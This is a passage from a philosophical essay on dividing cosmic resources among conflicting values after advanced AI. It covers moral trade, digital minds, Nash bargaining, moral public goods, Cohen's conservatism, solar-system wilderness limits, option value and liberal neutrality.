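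The two groups might agree on this division through moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines this as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to relieve poverty. Victoria offers to give 1 per cent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, so both think the deal makes the world better.

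Each party has to prefer the deal to the default, which is what happens without an agreement. If the default gives the common-sense majority half of the galaxies, it can trade most of them for things it values more. Forethought suggests that groups will differ in which places they want, how soon they want to use them and how much risk they will take. For example, the villager might exchange a claim to many distant galaxies, which aliens may already have settled, for certain control of one coast on Earth. But if the default gives the utilitarians everything, she has nothing to trade and has to rely on their generosity.

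### Sharing with digital minds

The beings that could benefit most from additional resources might not be human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiaries" for utility monsters, beings that are far better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. A conscious computer program might need much less energy than a person, live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, or feel pleasures that human brains can't produce.

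Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

| Policy | Super-beneficiaries | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

For a total utilitarian, policy C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom think that from an ordinary human perspective it may also be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If the economy grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01 per cent of it would equal today's entire economy. It therefore seems wise to make C more likely and both A and B less likely, especially for anyone who isn't sure which perspective is right.

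The difficult part is making the arrangement last. If everyone, human or digital, received an equal basic income, digital minds could copy themselves so quickly that each person's payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. If everyone also had an equal vote, digital minds would soon be an overwhelming majority and could change the rules on property. Humans might lose their 0.01 per cent even if elections were fair and the welfare system treated everyone alike.

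Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying. For example, anyone who creates a new mind might have to set aside enough money to support it first, and share a single vote with any copies of themselves. To test whether such limits would be unfair to digital minds, they imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Human societies would surely restrict reproduction in that case, so similar restrictions on digital minds needn't be discriminatory.

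Another suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect the human share. This might work, but it may not be acceptable to design someone's preferences so that they consent to an arrangement. Most people would be uneasy about doing this to children through genetic engineering.

### When a small share is not enough

No fixed amount can satisfy a want for positional goods. Suppose the villager wants her coast to hold at least a tenth of the world's wealth, so that outsiders can't ignore it. She needs 0.2 units when the world has 2, but 10 units when it has 100. If there are 20 billion galaxies, she needs 2 billion of them, so the Milky Way alone isn't enough. Such wants needn't be selfish. Forethought notes that on some egalitarian views, making well-off people even better off can be bad because it increases inequality. An egalitarian might therefore object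 to the division of the galaxies even if everyone in the Milky Way had an excellent life.

Other people care what happens outside their own share. Victoria wants to avoid eating meat, but she also wants animals not to suffer, so a galaxy full of vegetarians wouldn't satisfy her if people farmed animals cruelly in all the others. She could try to pay them to stop, but the price would rise with the size of their share. If kinder farming took a thousandth of their resources, full compensation for 20 billion galaxies would be 20 million galaxies, and Victoria has only one. She would have done better to make kinder farming a condition of the original deal, while she still had a claim to many of those galaxies. If the other owners cared even slightly about animals, they might agree without payment, because each would lose so little. Someone who wanted those galaxies left unused would be asking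 the owners to give up far more.

Threats could also make a small share inadequate. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice could commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Even if he does, he may wish that Alice had never existed. Moral trade, by contrast, leaves both parties better off than if they had never met.

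Forethought calculates how much harm threats could do if people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying them out. If good and bad things weigh equally, a future that would have been worth 100 is still worth 98, because it loses one unit of good and gains one unit of bad. But if bad things weigh a hundred times as much, that one unit of bad outweighs the 99 remaining units of good, and the future is worse than nothing. Threats are especially dangerous for satiable values on which extra good can't make up for extra bad.

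Forethought worries less about threats to destroy something good, because threatening a specific harm usually exerts the same pressure with fewer resources. This reasoning seems less reassuring for local values. A single bomb could threaten everything the villager cares about, because it is all on one coast, whereas threatening the same fraction of the utilitarian's projects would require attacking billions of galaxies.

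Laws might help, since most legal systems already forbid blackmail and threats of violence. However, Forethought doubts that it would be easy to write a law that stopped all such threats and was acceptable to everybody. Scrupulous people may also refuse to make threats, and could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

Finally, the villager needs some way to keep her share after the balance of power shifts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that compromises necessarily reflect the power of the parties, whatever people think about fairness. The villager might be in a strong position when she makes the deal but a very weak one a thousand years later. Under the deal to divide the galaxies, she gives up her claim to the distant ones at the start, while the utilitarians must keep leaving her alone forever.

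Victoria and Paul don't have this problem, because either can end the deal at any time. If Paul starts eating meat again, Victoria can stop giving to the poor. This works only because each still has something to withhold. Ord also points out that under most forms of consequentialism, where whether an action is right depends on its results, people should break a deal that nobody can enforce if doing so wouldn't harm their reputation. The total utilitarian is a consequentialist, so the villager has a particular reason to want enforcement.

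On the other hand, the utilitarians would gain very little by breaking this deal, since they would add only one galaxy to the 20 billion they already have. If breaking it carried more than a 1 in 20 billion chance of losing everything, perhaps in a war or through the collapse of similar agreements, they would do better to keep it. Even weak enforcement could therefore protect the villager from a single, well-informed utilitarian who controlled all the other galaxies. She would be in more danger if many groups controlled them. A crowded society of digital minds near the edge of the Milky Way might be desperate for the Milky Way's resources, however little they added to the total.

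Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would solve much of this problem. The villager would still have to get such a contract while she had something to offer in return.

### Why the date of the bargain matters

A person's price can change even if her values don't. Suppose a collector wants a comfortable home and, much more weakly, wants to own as many galaxies as possible for their own sake. If she spends $x$ units on her home and $y$ on her collection, her satisfaction is

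$$U(x,y) = \min(x,1) + 0.001\,y.$$

Suppose a person's first unit of resources gives her a perfect home and a satisfaction score of 1, and each further unit adds only 0.001, without limit. If there are 100 units, having one gives her 91 per cent of the satisfaction she could get from all of them, but if there are a million, it gives her about 0.1 per cent.

Suppose she and the utilitarian have to divide some resources. A standard rule from the economist John Nash is to choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the default. This rule doesn't require a common scale, because multiplying one person's scores by a constant doesn't change which division is best. If the default is that neither gets anything from the resources, the results are as follows.

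| What they are dividing | Collector gets | Utilitarian gets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, before she has a home | 1 | 99 |
| 100 units, when she already has a home | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 units, before she has a home | about 499,500 | about 500,500 |

In the first bargain, the collector badly needs 1 unit and hardly cares about the rest, so the utilitarian can have nearly everything. In the second, she has only her weak wish for galaxies. She and the utilitarian both want as many units as possible, so they divide them equally, even though her 50 units raise her score by only 0.05. The utilitarian has to give up far more units to satisfy her because she no longer has a need that a few units would meet.

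Forethought makes this point about Nash bargaining in general terms, saying that an agreement made now might satisfy people mainly by meeting their basic wants, but one made after they became rich could not. But in the third row, where the collector already takes account of a million units, she asks for nearly half of them even before she has a home. With these numbers, an early bargain requires giving up little only if it covers no more than 1,001 units. A deal made today about billions of galaxies would require giving up little only if people didn't yet care about owning them, or didn't expect to live long enough to enjoy them.

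That may well describe most people today. Forethought adds that people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they might agree more readily on a fair process now than after learning which result they prefer.

Waiting could therefore be bad for the total utilitarian in one respect, because by the time people bargain over the galaxies, she may face billions of rich collectors who also want them. The villager, who wants nothing else, will still need only 1 unit, but she may have less to bargain with if patient savers' wealth has grown faster than hers. Both could have reason to reach a binding agreement early, although the utilitarian would then have to decide what to give up before learning much about her own values.

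### Goods that everyone values a little

In 2025, Forethought doubted that people whose wants rise in direct proportion to their resources could gain much by trading with each other once everyone is rich. If one person wants worlds full of pleasure and another wants worlds full of wisdom, they might create beings that are both blissful and wise. But if each person's ideal is very specific, a compromise may be no better than keeping their resources separate. Superficial similarity doesn't help either, since two people who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

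Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how people could get round this problem by switching to something they all value slightly. They could gain far more this way than by looking for a use of their resources that is nearly ideal for each of them. Two people with a galaxy each could at most double what they have by finding such a use for both galaxies. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred people at once, which probably doesn't exist.

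Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill theirs with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all choose civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

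This is a moral public good, which is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. The economist Milton Friedman noted in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did the same. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano described a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble would like all the nobles to give money to the peasants, but none cares enough to give alone. Christiano concluded that redistribution through taxes could give both rich and poor a result they preferred.

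The 2026 essay also gives a calculation that includes wants with diminishing returns. Ten billion people share $100 trillion, so each has $10,000. Person $i$ has the utility function

$$u_i = \sqrt{x_i} + 0.025\,y_i + (5\times10^{-12})\,g.$$

Here $x_i$ is what she spends on basic needs and comforts, $y_i$ is what she spends on simulations of herself, and $g$ is what the whole world spends on the good that everyone values.

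| Who decides | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone spends $400 on basics, because after that another dollar does more for her spent on simulations. If everyone acts together, each dollar she contributes to the shared good brings in $10 billion in total. Her dollar is then worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations, so everyone gives up the simulations and cuts spending on basics to $100.

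Real people may not respond this way. Forethought notes that people who learn that a charity is much more effective than they thought rarely give it a much larger share of their income. If people always spend a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods, making those goods cheaper won't change the fraction. The result also requires people to agree, at least partly, on what is good.

People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Suppose a nationalist values a unit of resources spent on the nation a hundred times as much as a unit spent on the world. Pooling resources with a billion compatriots is then worth ten times as much to the nationalist as pooling them with all ten billion people. Local values could also benefit from such cooperation, if enough people share them.

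Getting everyone to contribute to a shared good is difficult, because each person would rather let the others pay. Forethought examined contracts that take effect only if 90 per cent of people sign. In a population of 100 million where each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves, the contract has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. If they value it at 0.001 per cent, the chance falls to 0.001 per cent, even though each signatory would get $900 of benefit for every $1 paid. People might even change their own values to avoid being asked to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks taxation is currently the best method.

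Another possibility is evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which someone treats her own choice as evidence of what similar beings will choose in parts of the universe she can never reach. If she contributes to something they all value, she can expect many of them to contribute too, so she has no reason to leave it to others. Even if this reasoning is sound, it offers the villager very little, because nobody in those distant places can do anything for her coast.

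Taxation could seriously harm her. Suppose $400 of basics would completely satisfy her and she cares about nothing else. If people act separately, she has $10,000 and gets everything she wants. If the government taxes everybody $9,900 to pay for the shared good, she has $100 left, a quarter of what she needs, while everyone with the utility function above is better off. Forethought acknowledges that governments make people pay for goods they don't value.

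The government could solve this problem by letting everyone keep their first $400. The villager would then be fully satisfied, and spending on the shared good would fall only from $99 trillion to $96 trillion. Since the exemption would apply to everybody, nobody could gain by pretending to have modest wants.

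## What happens to values that want things left alone?

A tax exemption can protect the villager because once she has enough to use, she doesn't mind what other people do with the rest. It doesn't protect her neighbour, who wants the bog at the end of the road left undrained. The neighbour could receive $400 million and still lose the bog if somebody drained it. Epsilon-magnanimity, the principle of giving each satiable value the tiny share of resources that would satisfy it, has the same limitation if the share is only a right to use resources. People with non-interventionist values want limits on use, and some of them count every unit that anyone uses as a loss, including the units in their own share.

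### A bog, a hundred moons and a drowned book

The bog's defender is the easiest to satisfy. As the economy grows, sparing one bog takes a shrinking share of the economy's resources, and an AI could gather as much as it liked elsewhere without harming her. But she is protected only if the guarantee specifically covers her bog.

Somebody else may want as much as possible left untouched, wherever it is. Each newly mined moon adds 1 to the utilitarian's score and takes 1 from hers. Dividing the galaxies would suit the villager well but would be terrible for her. Even if she received the whole Milky Way and kept every star in it untouched, she would have about a 20-billionth of what she wanted.

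A third person may object to power itself. In Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, the magician Prospero decides to give up his magic by breaking his staff and drowning his book of spells. If this person wants to give up only his own power, he is easy to satisfy, provided the AI lets him give his share away and doesn't hold it in trust in case he changes his mind. But he may want humanity as a whole to renounce the power to remake the solar system, and an AI that accumulates resources defeats that wish even if nobody ever spends them.

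The table gives each person's score under three policies, where 1 is everything they want.

| What the person wants | AI mines 99 moons and spares hers | AI takes control of all 100 and mines none | Nobody gains the power to mine any |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular moon intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As many moons intact as possible | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Humanity without the power to mine moons | 0 | 0 | 1 |

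The most careful form of deferral looks like the middle column, where the AI secures everything and alters nothing. In practice, the AI might have to mine one moon to build a fleet that could guard the other 99. Someone who wants as many intact moons as possible should accept that if the alternative is losing them all, but someone who wants to protect the particular moon that the AI mines would not.

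People who want things left alone are also at a disadvantage during a long wait, because untouched moons earn no return. Suppose a conservationist and a miner each own 50 moons. If the miner earns and reinvests 3 per cent a year, her holdings are worth about 19 times as much after a century. Unless untouched moons have risen in price, the conservationist's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 per cent to about 5. Christiano's suggestion that each person's AI can copy the most successful strategy doesn't help the conservationist, because that strategy is mining.

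### Cohen's defence of what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thought that nearly everyone sometimes wants to do this, and that they are right. One of his favourite examples was All Souls College in Oxford, where he was a professor. He thought there would be some reason not to tear the college down even if someone could put up a better one.

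Cohen gives three grounds for the bias. First, people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. Second, they can value it because of their own connection with it. Third, he thinks people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape them. He spends most of the paper on particular value. Suppose someone happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. On Cohen's view, she valued the old statue only for the amount of beauty in it, and so treated it as replaceable by anything with more.

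Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes Cohen's paper, writes the bias as a condition. One should replace $x$ with $y$ only if

$$y - x > \Delta(x),$$

where $x$ and $y$ stand for the value of each thing in itself and $\Delta(x)$ is the extra weight that $x$ gets for being the thing that exists. If a wood is worth 10 and its extra weight is 3, people should refuse to replace it with a garden worth 12 but accept one worth 14. Cohen knew that this has a price, and wrote that "conservatives sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

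A bias of this size gives little protection against advanced AI. It protects the wood when the replacement is only slightly better, but not when an AI could replace it with something worth 1,000. To protect the wood then, the extra weight would have to grow with the value of the best available replacement, and the bias would become close to a prohibition.

Bader objects that the garden would also get extra weight once it existed. Before the change, people compare a wood worth 13, including an extra weight of 3, with a garden worth 12, so they should keep the wood. If they make the garden anyway, and it also gets an extra weight of 3, they have something worth 15 in place of something worth 13. They should therefore dread the replacement beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect than to add units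 to their value.

The objection matters for deferral because the bias protects whatever exists when people decide. Suppose an AI spends a century covering a moon with mines and towns. By then the towns are the existing valuable things, and Cohen's bias favours keeping them over restoring the moon. Nebel (2021) makes a similar point in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, using the example of an All Souls College that has turned itself into a Christian rock label. A conservative would surely want to reverse the change, but Cohen's principle gives some reason to keep the label and none to bring back the college. Quigley (2024) writes in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that Cohen accepted this consequence of his view and considered it a shortcoming.

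The argument about the statue also has a gap. Quigley discusses Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter who cares about paintings themselves rather than the total amount of beauty in the world, but has no particular interest in preserving them. She might even destroy one of her old pictures to make a new one. So caring about things for their own sake doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to keep existing ones.

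Philosophers have tried to fill the gap in several ways, which differ in how much of the universe the bias would cover. Scheffler thinks the reason to keep a valuable thing is that people value it. Quigley bases the reason on attachments, which are painful to break, and adds that people who never accept what they have may be less happy even if their striving succeeds. Both accounts would protect the fishing villages but give little protection to a planet nobody has seen. Nebel thinks people should preserve things that matter for their own sake when continuing to exist is good for those things. He would include ecosystems and works of art, whether or not anyone is attached to them, but it is hard to see what could be good for a lifeless moon.

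Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. For example, a new college would lack the old one's history. This explanation gives unvisited asteroids no protection unless four billion years of undisturbed orbit counts as history.

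O'Brien (2021) offers a purer test in *Conservatism Reconsidered* by comparing two histories. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed and then ceases to exist. In the second, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, but only the first history contains its destruction. O'Brien argues that anyone who shares Cohen's attitude will prefer the second, and that this supports Cohen's thesis better than Cohen's own cases do. Quigley grants that some people may have this preference but doubts that anything so abstract explains why nearly everybody is loyal to what they have.

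### What "green" adds

Cohen said least about accepting things as given, though he called an attitude of universal mastery repugnant and, at the limit, insane. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *On green* explores much the same thought. The title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, which sorts outlooks into five colours. In Carlsmith's version, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power, red for passion, and green for nature, tradition and letting things be. His model of green is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who once calmed an earthquake but lets the rain fall on him when other wizards would send it away.

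People who don't share this outlook tend to translate it into terms they already accept. They may read it as a warning that nature is complicated and meddlers will probably get it wrong, as a concern for the rights of creatures that would suffer from the meddling, or as just good advice about not fighting what one is too weak to change. Carlsmith thinks greens do care about all of this. But if that were all they cared about, the case for leaving things alone would weaken as AI made people wiser and more powerful, and deferral would be an ideal policy for greens, who would hold back only until humanity had learned enough.

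Carlsmith imagines casually cutting down an ancient redwood for lumber and finds the idea repugnant. He says that doing so would lack "respect", though he admits that he can't define this clearly. His reason isn't that the forest might contain the next vaccine, that other people enjoy the tree, or that animals live in it, and he doesn't believe the tree is conscious.

Carlsmith also describes a joy in things that one hasn't mastered. People love somebody who can surprise them, and they surf partly because they don't control the sea. He worries that a future in which people could choose and control nearly everything might lose some of this joy, even if it were much better overall. He wonders whether a wise civilisation might, like Prospero, give up certain powers for reasons other than not knowing what those powers would do.

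For someone who feels this way, having an option can be a loss even if no one uses it. A surfer whose AI could flatten any wave on request is in a different position from one who has to surf whatever waves come, even if she never makes the request. An AI that maximises people's options would be acquiring for them the kind of power she doesn't want them to have.

On the other hand, Prospero could renounce magic only because he had it, and humanity likewise can't give up a power it never acquired, such as the ability to move planets. Deferral might therefore give people the chance to renounce power deliberately, after seeing what it could do. But the renunciation would fail if even a few people kept the means to use that power, and making sure that nobody did would itself take a great deal of power.

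Carlsmith is far from certain about any of this. He notes that people's respect for living things depends suspiciously on how big, old and charismatic they are, and suspects that people might not keep this respect if they thought it through. Nature isn't a clear guide either, since lumberjacks are as much a part of it as redwoods. When people really can replace something valuable with something better, he thinks they often should, after allowing for the downsides of the change and the wishes of those who love the old thing. His best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in more radical change.

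Leaving things alone can also conflict with preserving them. Carlsmith describes the northern white rhinoceros, whose last male died on 19 March 2018. Two females remained, under guard and unable to bear young. Anyone who wants the subspecies to survive has to intervene constantly, probably by implanting fertilised eggs in another subspecies. It would die out under a strict rule of non-intervention.

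### One eighth of the solar system

These disagreements have begun to reach space policy. Likavčan (2025), in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?*, contrasts conservationist and constructivist ways of thinking about how to protect other planets. The astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan (2019) had already proposed, in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, that humanity should develop at most one eighth of the Solar System and set the rest aside.

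An eighth is less restrictive than it sounds. An eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's estimated reserves of iron ore. The limit matters because an economy that reached it through exponential growth would have about 60 years to stop growing before it had used everything. At 3.5 per cent a year, the amount that people use doubles about every 20 years, so in 400 years it would grow about a million-fold and reach the limit. If growth continued, people would have used a quarter of the solar system's resources 20 years later, half after 40 years and all of them after 60.

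Elvis and Milligan argue from prudence, and they use "wilderness" to mean little more than places off-limits to development. The fraction has no moral significance of its own. Once use reaches a limit of $1/2^n$, $n$ more doublings would use up everything, so a limit of an eighth leaves three. If people instead used the same amount every year and took 400 years to reach an eighth, they would have 2,800 years left and could safely set a much higher limit.

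Advanced AI could instead be a reason to lower the limit. If the economy doubled every year, as Hanson thinks possible, three doublings would give only three years' warning. To keep 60 years of warning, people would have to stop after using about a billionth of a billionth of the resources. A rule meant for an economy growing at 3.5 per cent a year would need either a far lower limit or institutions that could halt growth almost at once.

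Even so, the proposal would leave 87.5 per cent of the solar system untouched, far more than any guaranteed share would give someone who wants as much as possible left alone. For people who want to protect particular places, it would also matter which eighth is used. Elvis and Milligan also discuss planetary parks, which would protect chosen sites. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* mentions the Valles Marineris canyon on Mars and the icy rings of Saturn as places that might stay off-limits.

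It also describes possible trade-offs, such as protecting a larger share of the asteroid belt if a large population on Mars one day needed more than an eighth of the planet. This swap would keep the total amount of wilderness the same, but it would not console someone who loved the part of Mars that was lost. People who want humanity to renounce power would get almost nothing from the proposal, because it permits a million-fold increase in what humanity uses.

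### Option value as an argument for conservation

Economists first developed the idea of option value largely to explain why people should leave wild places alone, though some advocates of deferral use it to justify gathering resources. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, credits John Krutilla's article "Conservation Reconsidered" with getting economists interested in wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the formal argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

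In their model, people can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again later. Development, such as flooding a valley, is irreversible. People can still flood a preserved valley next year, and in the meantime they may learn how much it is worth to them in its natural state.

Suppose a developed valley yields 6 in each of two periods. A preserved valley yields 4 in the first period and either 12 or 0, with equal chances, in the second. Its expected yield in the second period is therefore 6, the same as the developed valley's.

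| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Preserve now, and decide later without learning anything | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Preserve now, learn the valley's value, then decide | 4 | 9 | 13 |

If people will learn nothing more about the valley's value, they should develop it now. If they will learn its value later, they can wait, then preserve it if it is worth 12 and develop it if it is worth 0, which yields 9 on average. The chance to learn adds 3, called the quasi-option value, which is enough to reverse the decision. Waiting is better even though nobody in the example dislikes risk, because people still have a choice only if the valley is preserved.

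Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, cite an application to part of a national park in central Thailand. They also discuss when, if ever, to fell a stand of old-growth redwoods in California that gives people pleasure as long as it stands. Carlsmith said he did not have that kind of reason in mind when he looked up at a redwood. The calculation protects the trees because people might turn out to value them highly, and it does not include respect for the trees.

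So the argument supports people who want things left alone only under some conditions. The valley's defender already knows what she wants, and waiting raises her chance of keeping the valley from zero to one half, but people may still flood it after they learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that people gain nothing by delaying if they can't learn anything useful. A moral disagreement that no amount of reflection could resolve would therefore give no reason of this kind to wait.

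The argument also depends on which act is irreversible. Suppose that waiting permanently spoils the best opportunities for development, as it might for galaxies that are moving out of reach, so that a late start yields only 2 instead of 6. Preservation is then partly irreversible too. Preserving the valley until people learn more yields $4 + (12+2)/2 = 11$, so they should develop it at once. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, discusses two versions of option value, one from environmental economics and one from the theory of investment. Both apply to postponing an investment as well as to preserving an ecosystem, so the mathematics doesn't favour wilderness in particular.

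But mining a moon is the kind of act that counts as irreversible in Arrow and Fisher's model. To justify a mine by option value, an AI's makers would first have to show that waiting would mean losing something important.

### Bargaining over a hundred moons

Instead of leaving the decision to whoever learns most, people who want to use the moons and people who want to leave them alone could try to make a deal. Suppose there are 100 identical moons. If people mine $x$ of them, the user scores $x$ and the conservationist scores $100 - x$. Nash's rule maximises the product of their gains,

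$$(x - d_U)(100 - x - d_C),$$

where $d_U$ and $d_C$ are what the user and the conservationist get if they reach no agreement. If both defaults are 0, the best division is 50 each.

Disagreement would leave both of them with nothing only in strange cases, such as a war that shattered every moon, so that none was intact or worth mining. Usually, a moon that nobody mines stays as the conservationist wants it. If they can't agree, the user gets all 100 moons where the law lets anyone mine without an agreement, and the conservationist gets all 100 where mining requires everybody's consent.

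| What happens without an agreement | Default (user, conservationist) | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| A war ruins every moon | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| Anyone may mine | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Nobody may mine without consent | 0, 100 | 0, 100 |
| A scramble mines 50, ruins 40 and spares 10 | 50, 10 | 70, 30 |

In general, each side gets its default plus half of what disagreement would waste. If the default gives every moon to one side or the other, nothing is wasted and no other division would be better for both, so each side gets only its default. Generosity is also less likely to help here than it was for the villager, because a conservationist who wants 50 moons left alone is asking the user to give up half of all the moons.

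For this reason, the rule that applies during deferral could matter more to conservationists than the negotiations at the end. If the AI mines freely while people reflect, there may be no intact moons left when negotiations begin. If the AI needs consent to mine each moon, the conservationist can refuse until the user offers her something else she wants.

Brian Tomasik gives a more hopeful example in his essay on compromise from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal advocates want to end that suffering even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. In the example, the two sides race to control the first artificial general intelligence, with equal chances of winning. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so each has an expected value of 50 from the race.

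Tomasik suggests a compromise in which the animal advocates would remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species, and might add lifelike robots or simulated animals that feel no pain. Each side might then get about 60 for certain.

This works because the two sides care about different features of the same ecosystems. If 100 moons are identical, the two sides' scores add up to 100 however the moons are divided, so neither side can get more than the 50 it would expect from an even chance of winning them all unless the other gets less. But suppose 50 of the moons are beautiful and 50 are rich in metal. The conservationist scores 1.6 for each beautiful moon left intact and 0.4 for each metallic one, while the user scores 1.6 for mining a metallic moon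 and 0.4 for mining a beautiful one. Winning all the moons is still worth 100 to either side. If they leave the beautiful moons alone and mine the metallic ones, each side gets 80, compared with the 50 it would expect from an evenly matched fight.

The default still matters. A user who is already allowed to mine everything has 100 and would lose 20 by agreeing, and the conservationist has no moons to offer in return. Tomasik's ecologists can bargain because they have a real chance of winning the race.

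Some people who want things left alone would not gain from compromise. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk considers an agent for whom the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. The agent would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the reachable universe to a guarantee of half, because half the matter makes a brain worth only a quarter as much. Someone who wants humanity to give up a power completely may also prefer the gamble. If she scores an outcome 100 when humanity gives up the power to mine moons altogether and 0 otherwise, a 50% chance of that outcome is worth 50 to her, while a treaty that protects 60 moons is worth nothing.

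Some people hold certain places sacred, and Tomasik notes that offering people money for something sacred can make them less willing to give it up. They seem more willing to give up one sacred thing in exchange for another. A group with a holy mountain might refuse ten galaxies for it, but let miners build a road across its lower slopes if the miners gave up a holy site of their own.

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave. Each faction could take its own region, or all of them could agree on what the probes should carry. An early deal would suit conservationists especially well, because their wealth grows slowly if at all, and because nobody would have to give up existing mines. But it would be hard to check that people in distant galaxies keep their word. Tomasik suggests that each galaxy could contain a balance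 of factions to watch one another, but this would mean settling watchers even in galaxies that the deal was meant to leave alone.

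## Is unequal benefit a hidden victory?

Nearly every public policy helps some values more than others. A new railway is worth more to a town that wants to grow than to one that wants to stay small, but this alone doesn't show that the transport ministry secretly favours growth. Similarly, an AI that accumulates resources may help the utilitarian, do little for the villager and harm the conservationist without anyone having acted unfairly. Political philosophers have argued for decades about when a state that affects its citizens' values unequally can still call itself neutral, and their distinctions help show what advocates of deferral are promising.

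### Kinds of neutrality

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, looks separately at the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself and its effects. This gives four things that "neutral" could mean:

- *Neutrality of effect*: the rule makes no value system more likely to succeed than another.
- *Neutrality of aim*: nobody adopts the rule in order to help or hinder a particular value system.
- *Neutrality of justification*: the defence of the rule doesn't assume that one value system is better than another.
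- *Neutrality of treatment*: the rule gives every value system the same amount of help or hindrance, even if some do better with it than others.

Suppose legislators give one church special privileges. They have no opinion on whether its teachings are true, but they expect people to respect the state more if it associates itself with the majority's religion. Their aim and their justification are both neutral, yet most people would say a state with an official church is not neutral. Patten concludes that neutral intentions are too easy a test of whether a state is neutral.

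Neutral effects are too hard to achieve. If the law lets people leave the religion they grew up in, dull and unpopular ways of life will lose followers they could have kept by force. Patten takes this point partly from Will Kymlicka, who argued in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) that critics misread liberal theory when they accuse the liberal state of favouring individualists. Few liberals think the state owes compensation to dull ways of life that lose followers.

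Patten prefers neutrality of treatment. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to anyone who wants to play a team sport. Many people want to play softball but only a handful want to play cricket, so the cricketers never get a proper game. The town has still treated both sports alike, because it has given both groups the same right to the field.

Advocates of deferral promise neutrality of justification when they say that people with very different moral views could accept it, but they can't promise neutrality of effect. Raz, who rejects neutrality as an ideal for the state, distinguished two ways a policy can help a value succeed, by winning it more followers or by making it easier to live by. Accumulation makes scope-sensitive values easier to live by almost at once. It may also win them followers later, if their holders become rich enough to influence everyone else.

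If neutrality of justification were enough, none of this would count against deferral. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) defends such a view. It treats a policy as neutral if the state can justify it publicly, meaning the people it coerces have sufficient reasons of their own to comply, even if its effects are unequal.

Option preservation does well by that standard, because the utilitarian, the villager and the conservationist all have their own reasons to want an AI that prevents a war. Accumulating more resources than safety requires does badly, because the villager has no use for the extra and the conservationist has a strong reason to oppose it. Arguing that the utilitarian gains more than the conservationist loses requires a common scale, and choosing one largely settles how much each view counts. Most people may well vote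 for growth, but a policy justified that way rests on majority support rather than on reasons that everyone shares.

The AI treats the villager neutrally, but not the conservationist. If it invests everyone's holdings at the same return, the villager, like the cricketers, gets the same help as everybody else and has less use for it. The conservationist is more like someone who loved the field for its grass before the town paved it for parking. She can park there like everyone else, but the town has destroyed what she valued.

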